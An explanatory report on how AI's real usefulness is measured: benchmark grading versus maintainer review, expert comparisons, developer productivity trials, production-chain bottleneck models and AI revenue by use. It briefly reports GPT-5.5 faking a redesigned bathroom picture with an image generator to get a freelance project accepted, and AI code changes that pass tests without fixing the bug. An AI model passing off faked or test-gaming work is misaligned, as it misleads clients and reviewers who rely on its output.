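Automated grading can also give full marks to work that a professional would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 real bug fixes from 12 popular Python projects, and most of the bugs are simple, according to Epoch AI. The AI changes the code based on a description of the bug, and the project's automated tests check whether the change works.

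METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Most had passed the automated tests. To check whether the tests rejected good work, METR included 31 that had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

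The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

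The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't fix the bug, or introduced a new one.

These failures differ greatly in severity. A maintainer may tidy up a clumsy fix in minutes, but a fix that passes the tests without solving the problem can mislead everyone who relies on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than the model before it, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Later Claude models improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

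METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they would normally use. The study covers only simple changes to three projects, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ today. Merge rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

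Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests for one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 bugs, and they judged a change to be a valid solution for only one of those bugs.

An AI judge can overestimate how often models complete freelance projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human decisions on older models' freelance projects, then tried it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress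 even though its percentages are wrong.

The need for automatic scoring affects which tasks go into a benchmark. Sun and colleagues exclude tasks such as "design a role-playing game with monsters" because there is no single result to check. They include requests to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients probably ask for original games more often than copies.

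### Which version would an expert prefer?

OpenAI's GDPval relies on human judgment, so it can include work with no single right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues picked 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, such as nursing management, law and software development, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

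For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a professional. In October 2025 they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, the best result of any model. OpenAI's own models had improved from 12.5% with GPT-4o to 39.0% with GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better.

An expert's preference for one version doesn't show whether the other was usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version, which fits the 71% agreement between experts on the original comparisons. Counting every loss as a failure will underestimate how much of the work a firm could use.

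Counting wins also gives every loss the same weight. The experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losses to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, so about 1.8% of its work would have been catastrophic. A professional's work cost an average of $361 per task. If nobody checked GPT-5's work and each catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, those failures alone would cost more than paying professionals to do every task.

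Appearance affects the results too. Opus 4.1 did especially well in layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A firm that needs correct figures might prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because some outputs had features that could identify the model. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

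### Why tests of real work disagree so widely

The best published scores on these tests range from 15.8% to 65%:

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, October 2025 | Professional tasks in 44 occupations | Work that experts rate at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026 | Computer-based projects in 55 fields | Tasks with full marks, mostly from a program | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
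| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Freelance projects | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work, October 2026 | Tasks that Epoch's staff do | Average share of the marking criteria met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

The age of the models explains only part of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores, because GPT-5 scored 39.0% on the first and 1.7% on the second in the same month. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so most of GPT-5's gap probably comes from the tasks. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include a lot of video, audio, 3D modelling and architecture. Both tests use real work, but neither matches the mix of tasks at a typical firm, so the exposure effect applies to both.

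The difference in tasks can even reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 on the Berkeley benchmark, by 24.0% to 22.0%, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. Fable 5 also had three times the budget on those projects, so the tasks may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The definition of success matters just as much. The 65% that Hong and colleagues report for work at Epoch is an average over marking criteria, so an AI could score 65% without finishing any task. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark described in *Work Agents*, passes an answer if it contains at least 75% of the required facts. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, is stricter. It reports pass^8, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all eight attempts.

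The scoring rule also affects how fast AI seems to improve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found gradual improvement across a wide range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score stayed below 5% for months and then nearly quadrupled. The same steady improvement can produce both patterns, because the Index gives a project no credit until a client would accept it. At the Index's launch, no agent scored above 2.5%, but head-to-head comparisons showed that newer models generally came closer to finishing the projects than older ones.

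A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing AI on its own work, as Epoch did. But Epoch used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and a firm whose errors are expensive would need many more.

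## What happens to output when workers use AI?

Firms that use AI usually give it to employees instead of handing it whole jobs. The employees use it for some tasks, check its output and do the rest themselves. These firms need to know the uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a worker's speed or output. Someone who uses AI to finish six hours' work in four has an uplift of 1.5.

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who took up AI early and whose projects record every change. Estimates of AI's effect on their productivity range from a decline to more than a doubling. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers measure the time a task takes, while others measure the amount of code or the number of finished products.

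### METR's developer trials

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on mature projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Quartz (2026).

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because many later estimates of uplift rely on workers' self-reports.

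METR (2026) published a follow-up in February 2026, using data from August 2025 onward. It covers 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results are changes in completion time, so a negative number means that AI made the work faster:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
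| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR estimated that a task that took a returning developer 100 minutes without AI took about 82 minutes with it, an uplift of 1.22. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. For new recruits, the uplift was only 1.04. The intervals for both groups include zero change in time, so AI may have made no difference.

METR considers these data very weak evidence about the size of the effect, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

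A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each by hand, and AI cuts each by 4%. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show a 4% saving, although AI would cut the total time for all ten tasks by about 20%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data for signs of this. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the data were missing and that the missing half had gains near the top of the observed range, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. That assumption is deliberately generous, and no reanalysis can measure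 the savings on tasks that nobody submitted.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. As AI improves and its effect grows, it will be harder to find people who will work without it, so trials of this kind will become less informative.

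### Working faster and producing more value

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: the speed gain on the tasks a worker would have done anyway, the gain in the value of all the work, and the speed gain on the tasks the worker chooses once AI is available. The gain in value lies between the two speed gains.

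Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, the usual work takes 30 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.33. The researcher spends the other ten hours on interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would now take 140 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.5. But nobody would have spent 100 hours on those charts. If they are worth the same as 15 hours of the usual work, the value of the week's output has risen from 40 to 55 hours of usual work, an uplift of about 1.4. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks like these charts "Cadillac tasks".

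Even the survey answers about value may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could see, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

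### A company that doubled its code changes

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests within a year.

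The company met its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same calendar month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, their main estimate. The size of the gain remains uncertain because other statistical methods give smaller effects and developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

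Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled by nine months, so a trial that lasts a few weeks would miss most of the increase. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The weaker result in older repositories fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the developers worked on mature projects.

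The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the extra work was not mostly routine maintenance.

AI was cheap relative to what it produced. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about $37 for each extra pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or about $61 if it caused only the 1.46-fold rise. Neither figure includes the time people spent on the work.

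Reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review therefore rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell.

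This had no visible effect on the share of changes that developers later reverted. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a crude measure. They miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain, problems that become expensive when verification costs too much. Data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that among the 22,000 developers in Faros's data, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output.

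He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. The company was keen on AI, put no cap on its use and had plenty of new code.

### From more code to more software

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. Customers want a working application, which requires someone to write code, combine it into changes, have them reviewed, and package the result as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI affected each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects.

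The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It examined autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, separately from agents that write code under a developer's supervision. The last column also includes agents that work unsupervised.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools together |
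|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

A developer with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as much code, made 2.8 times as many commits and put out 1.3 times as many releases.

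People may adopt a tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, became more active, but the increase soon disappeared. Users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting increase of about 23% in commits. Even if the whole Docker increase were due to when people adopted it, supervised agents would still have raised commits considerably.

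More app releases have not brought more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new products on Google's Android and Chrome stores did not rise either.

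The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for them and no way of finding them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, as well as improvements to existing apps. If AI mostly helps developers improve popular apps, a count of new apps won't show the benefit.

### Why gains shrink along a production chain

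Each stage adds human effort to the previous stage's output. If AI speeds up only the first stage, people at the later stages become the bottleneck.

The simplest formula for this treats output as a product of two inputs. If coding takes up a share β of a job, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, then

output = C^β × N^(1 − β)

If code rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, the uplift in total output is

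U = M^β

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this to Anthropic in a July 2026 note. The note gives his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. U would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding was half the job, and 8^0.25, or about 1.7, if it was a quarter.

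When β is small, a large speedup may raise total output only a little. METR (2026) gives an example in which AI makes some tasks five times as fast. Those tasks are weighted at about 11% of the work, so total output rises by only around 17%. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because people tend to use AI for the tasks it does best.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a fixed-proportions model it can't, and the slowest step sets the limit. Suppose every feature needs one hour of coding and one hour of design and review, so a developer finishes 20 in a 40-hour week. If coding becomes eight times as fast, each feature takes 67.5 minutes and the developer finishes about 36, or 1.8 times as many. If coding takes no time, the developer finishes 40, twice as many. These gains assume the developer can spend the saved hours on design and review.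 If a separate reviewer was already fully occupied, the team would finish no more features than before.

Two models in economics build on the same idea. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the quality of every step together. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, 60% of products work. Perfecting five of the steps raises that to 77%, but if one step goes right only half the time, at most 50% of products can work. In weak-link models, which Charles Jones developed in 2011, strong steps can compensate a little for weak ones, so output depends mostly on the weakest step.

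Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to their results for autocomplete. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A, output at the next rises by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is how strongly a stage depends on its input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is how easily more of that input can replace human effort. σ is zero under fixed proportions and one in the simple formula U = M^β. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3.

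Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. From that factor, the formula predicts 54% more files. Each result is then the input to the next round, which gives 30% more commits and, after three further rounds, 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51% for files, 36% for commits and 10% for releases. If code were free and unlimited (an infinite A), the term A^ρ would vanish, and the formula would predict only 59% more files and, after all five rounds, still only about 9% more releases.

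On this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains available from faster typing. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which they could do only by helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It assumes that every stage works alike and that people don't shift their time between stages. But it suggests that a modest improvement in testing or review could now be worth more than another large improvement in code-writing.

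### How much more do Anthropic's researchers produce?

Kwa's estimate and the GitHub results seem to conflict. Supervised agents multiplied lines of code on GitHub by about 8.4, close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. If coding is half the job, the formula U = M^β gives a 2.9-fold uplift, but releases rose only 1.2-fold.

Counting releases may miss some of the gain, because a release can contain more than it used to. Kwa also argues that Anthropic's figures rule out coding and other work having to grow in fixed proportion. If they did, and coding was half the job, code output could at most double. In his model, the estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. An elasticity as low as 0.3 would mean that coding had become 114 times as fast and that researchers spent only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible.

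But this argument works only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, the real increase is 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write a lot of code that they barely need. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He still thinks an uplift of about 2.5 is most likely, partly because the calculation ignores any help AI gives with work other than coding.

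When researchers become more productive, AI development speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup from labour alone is the researchers' productivity uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would make research and development 1.77 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

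METR has since examined Anthropic directly, over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The pace is also measured on benchmarks, mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

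### Does a better model produce more work?

Most of these studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but a firm that already uses AI has to decide whether to pay for a better model. In June 2026, a US export-control order unintentionally provided a test by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5. For about two and a half weeks, its users in Claude Code had to go back to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Fable 5 scores 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%.

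In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard used an interruption in developers' access to a better model as a natural experiment. Losing the model barely changed how much of their work was accepted into projects, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Five model upgrades during 2026 produced no reliable increase either. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than moving to a better one.

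This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, for three of the upgrades, the comparison group had only 17 to 27 developers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Developers may also have used the better model to attempt harder changes or to finish earlier in the day, neither of which would show up in a count of merged work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, points the other way. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, an uplift of 1.8 times from the better model alone. Because everyone had AI and worked on the same task, nobody had reason to refuse to take part to avoid working without AI, or could withhold tasks from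 the study. METR describes the experiment as a pilot, and it covers only one task.

The production chain could explain both results. METR's participants worked alone and could measure their own success by timing the program. The developers in Hua's study needed somebody else to accept their changes, and a better model doesn't give that person more time to review them. Demirer and colleagues' data also fit this explanation. Commits, which come before review, rose sharply among early users of Claude Code after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

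### Outside software

Studies of other office work mostly find smaller gains than recent studies of software work. Demirer and colleagues put the usual range at 15% to 50% across customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of these studies tested early chatbots, so they provide little evidence about what today's agents could do.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. In this work, the task is nearly the same as the final product, so there are no later stages in which the gain could shrink. The firm benefits directly, by serving more customers or employing fewer people.

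In consulting and law, more steps separate a worker's draft from the final result. A consultant's analysis goes to a manager and then to a client, who may or may not act on it, and someone has to check the citations and argument in a lawyer's draft. Experiments in these fields usually stop at the draft, so they can show that people write faster but not that a firm completes more cases or gives better advice. Mistakes can also cancel the gain. In an experiment with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved work on most tasks, but consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities.

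Publishing offers the closest parallel to the app stores. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers still seem to have benefited, because many obscure books can each please a few people. Demirer and colleagues looked for the same benefit in apps and didn't find it.

The studies disagree about which workers gain most. He and colleagues note that in writing and customer support, less experienced workers improved more than experts. In software, the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that up to early 2025, beginners used AI most but only experienced programmers became more productive. He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers. A programmer needs experience to recognise when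 suggested code is wrong, whereas a support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged.

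## Which uses of AI do customers pay for?

Businesses pay for most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and coding stands out among business uses. Neither company publishes a full breakdown of revenue by use, but together they disclose enough for a rough one.

### Revenue by use

OpenAI took in just over $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half from businesses and half from consumers, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. Business revenue must therefore have risen from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so business customers supplied three quarters of the growth.

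A little over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly 8%, pay for a subscription. OpenAI's two-way revenue split doesn't separate subscriptions from advertising, but even if all the consumer revenue came from subscribers, they would be paying only about $17 a month each. Anthropic sells no advertising, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

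Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from usage charges and $3.22 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. The subscriptions include business plans, so individual subscribers accounted for less than 20% of the total.

These figures give a range for the consumer share of the two companies' combined revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. If Anthropic's split stayed the same, the consumer share was between 19% and 31%. The low figure assumes that all of Anthropic's subscribers are businesses, and the high figure assumes that none are. The true share may be somewhat higher, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, where it counts more of each sale as revenue than OpenAI does.

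Anthropic's business customers have also expanded their use quickly. By September 2026, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Growth in spending by existing customers is better evidence of usefulness than a count of new customers, because existing customers have already tried the product on their own work.

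Neither company reports revenue from customer service, but figures from specialist sellers give some idea of the market's size. Sierra, a start-up that builds customer-service agents, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Intercom, a larger rival, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its agent resolves, so the buyer pays nothing when the agent hands the customer to a person. But Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. This can include customers who give up in frustration, and the buyer has to read transcripts to find out how often that happens.

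### Why coding agents sell

When a developer gives Claude Code a task such as fixing a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the changes for review, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. Claude Code's revenue run rate reached $1 billion within six months of its public launch in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It had passed $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

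Anthropic's total run rate that month was $14 billion, so Claude Code supplied about 18% of it. Coding's share was larger, because other companies also pay Anthropic to use its models in their own coding tools. The September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies that sort Claude conversations by type of work, measured use rather than revenue. It found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude.

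People who code with Claude can also spend far more than those who don't. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the heaviest coders with the average non-coder. A fairer figure is the $856 a month per developer at the company He and colleagues studied, which is more than 11 times $75, although that company was unusually keen on AI.

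Coding does well on all three of the quantities that determine whether AI is worth paying for:

- **Verification cost.** Tests can check much of a program's behaviour within seconds. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents to work and found that coding was a rare case with fast automatic checks. Agents that handle insurance approvals, by contrast, get feedback only when a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money.
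- **Error cost.** The agent works on a copy of the code, and the team can throw away a bad change before any customer sees it. Even after release, a team can often go back to the previous version.
- **Reliability.** Agents still fail often, but their users are mostly programmers who can recognise a bad answer, explain what is wrong and ask for another attempt.

The break-even formula shows how much the first two matter. Suppose a programmer charges $100 to make a change and $100 to redo it, and the AI costs $5. With good tests, checking costs $15 and catches 95% of faults, and a missed fault costs $500. The AI then breaks even at a reliability of 33%. Without tests, the programmer has to read everything closely. If that costs $50 and catches 80% of faults, the threshold rises to 75%. If the tests are good but a missed fault costs $5,000 because nobody can undo it, the threshold is 77%.

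Many firms employ programmers at similar wages to do similar tasks, so sales of coding agents should jump once the agents reach break-even. You and Bye offer such a jump as one possible explanation for the 2026 surge in AI revenue. On this view, coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Revenue growth from coding agents might slow similarly once most programmers have one.

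The dates fit this reading. Claude Code took about six months to reach its first $1 billion and only about three more, just after the release of Opus 4.5, to add another $1.5 billion. But word of mouth can also make a popular product grow this way. Hua's study of model upgrades favours that explanation, because developers' output rose much more when they first adopted a coding agent than when they moved to a better one. Both explanations could be true, since a firm may hear about an agent only after other firms have found it good enough to keep.

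If coding has a special advantage, agents for other office work should sell less well. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, believes they do. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, that AI developers haven't yet built a product outside coding that meaningfully raises most office workers' productivity. Anthropic has given investors some evidence to the contrary. It told them that adoption of Claude Cowork, an agent released in January 2026 that works with files and applications, had outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. But Anthropic had far more existing customers when it released Cowork than when it released Claude Code, and each Cowork user may spend little.

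### Why mathematics earns so little

Research mathematics passes the same three checks, arguably more easily than coding does. A program can verify a formal proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. AI is very reliable on FrontierMath and unreliable on open problems, but this matters little when proofs are so easy to check. GPT-6 Astra attempted the 68 open Erdős problems and solved two, at a cost of at most $10,200 per solution, including the failed attempts. Paying a mathematician to work on one of the problems for two months would cost more.

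Accounts of AI revenue rarely mention mathematics. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, attributed growth in business revenue to coding, cybersecurity and an agent platform called Dots, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

The three quantities can't explain this, because they determine whether AI is cheaper than a person for a given task, not how much of that task customers want to buy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.7 million software developers and about 2,000 mathematicians outside university teaching. At typical salaries, employers pay the developers more than $200 billion a year and the mathematicians roughly $250 million. If an AI company earned a tenth of each amount, it would make over $20 billion a year from software and about $25 million from mathematics. Universities employ many more mathematicians, but they pay them largely to teach, and the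 theorems they prove aren't sold.

Mathematical skill may still earn money indirectly, by making a model better at engineering or finance or by attracting subscribers who are impressed by it. That revenue would appear under other headings. But a firm that wants to predict which AI abilities will earn the most should look at how much people already spend on the work each ability would do, how reliable the AI is, and how much errors and checking cost.

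### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of business adoption range from about a tenth of firms to more than half, mainly because they measure different things.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the best sample, about 1.2 million employers of all sizes and industries. The Bureau asks them every two weeks about the previous two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about one firm in ten said yes. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17% by the end of the year. This doesn't mean that adoption nearly doubled, because a builder who used a chatbot to write to customers could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The headline share also counts every firm equally, so a café with five employees affects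 it as much as a bank with 50,000.

Ramp's AI Index counts a business as an adopter if it pays for AI tools by card or invoice. By that measure, adoption reached 56.1% in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month, according to Nolan. Unlike survey answers, payment records don't depend on memory or question wording, but they miss free tools and subscriptions that employees buy for themselves. A larger problem is that the index covers only Ramp's customers, who are more likely than the average American firm to be young technology companies.

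Many of these firms pay for more than one model. In August, 43.8% of businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.1% paid for any AI, at least 27.5% must have paid both, which is about half of adopters.

For its Economic Index, Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by task, so the index shows what people use one company's model for, but not how many businesses use AI. In March 2026, Anthropic published a chart comparing the tasks AI could in theory do with those it had seen people do with Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory do 94% of tasks, and Anthropic had seen people use Claude for 33%.

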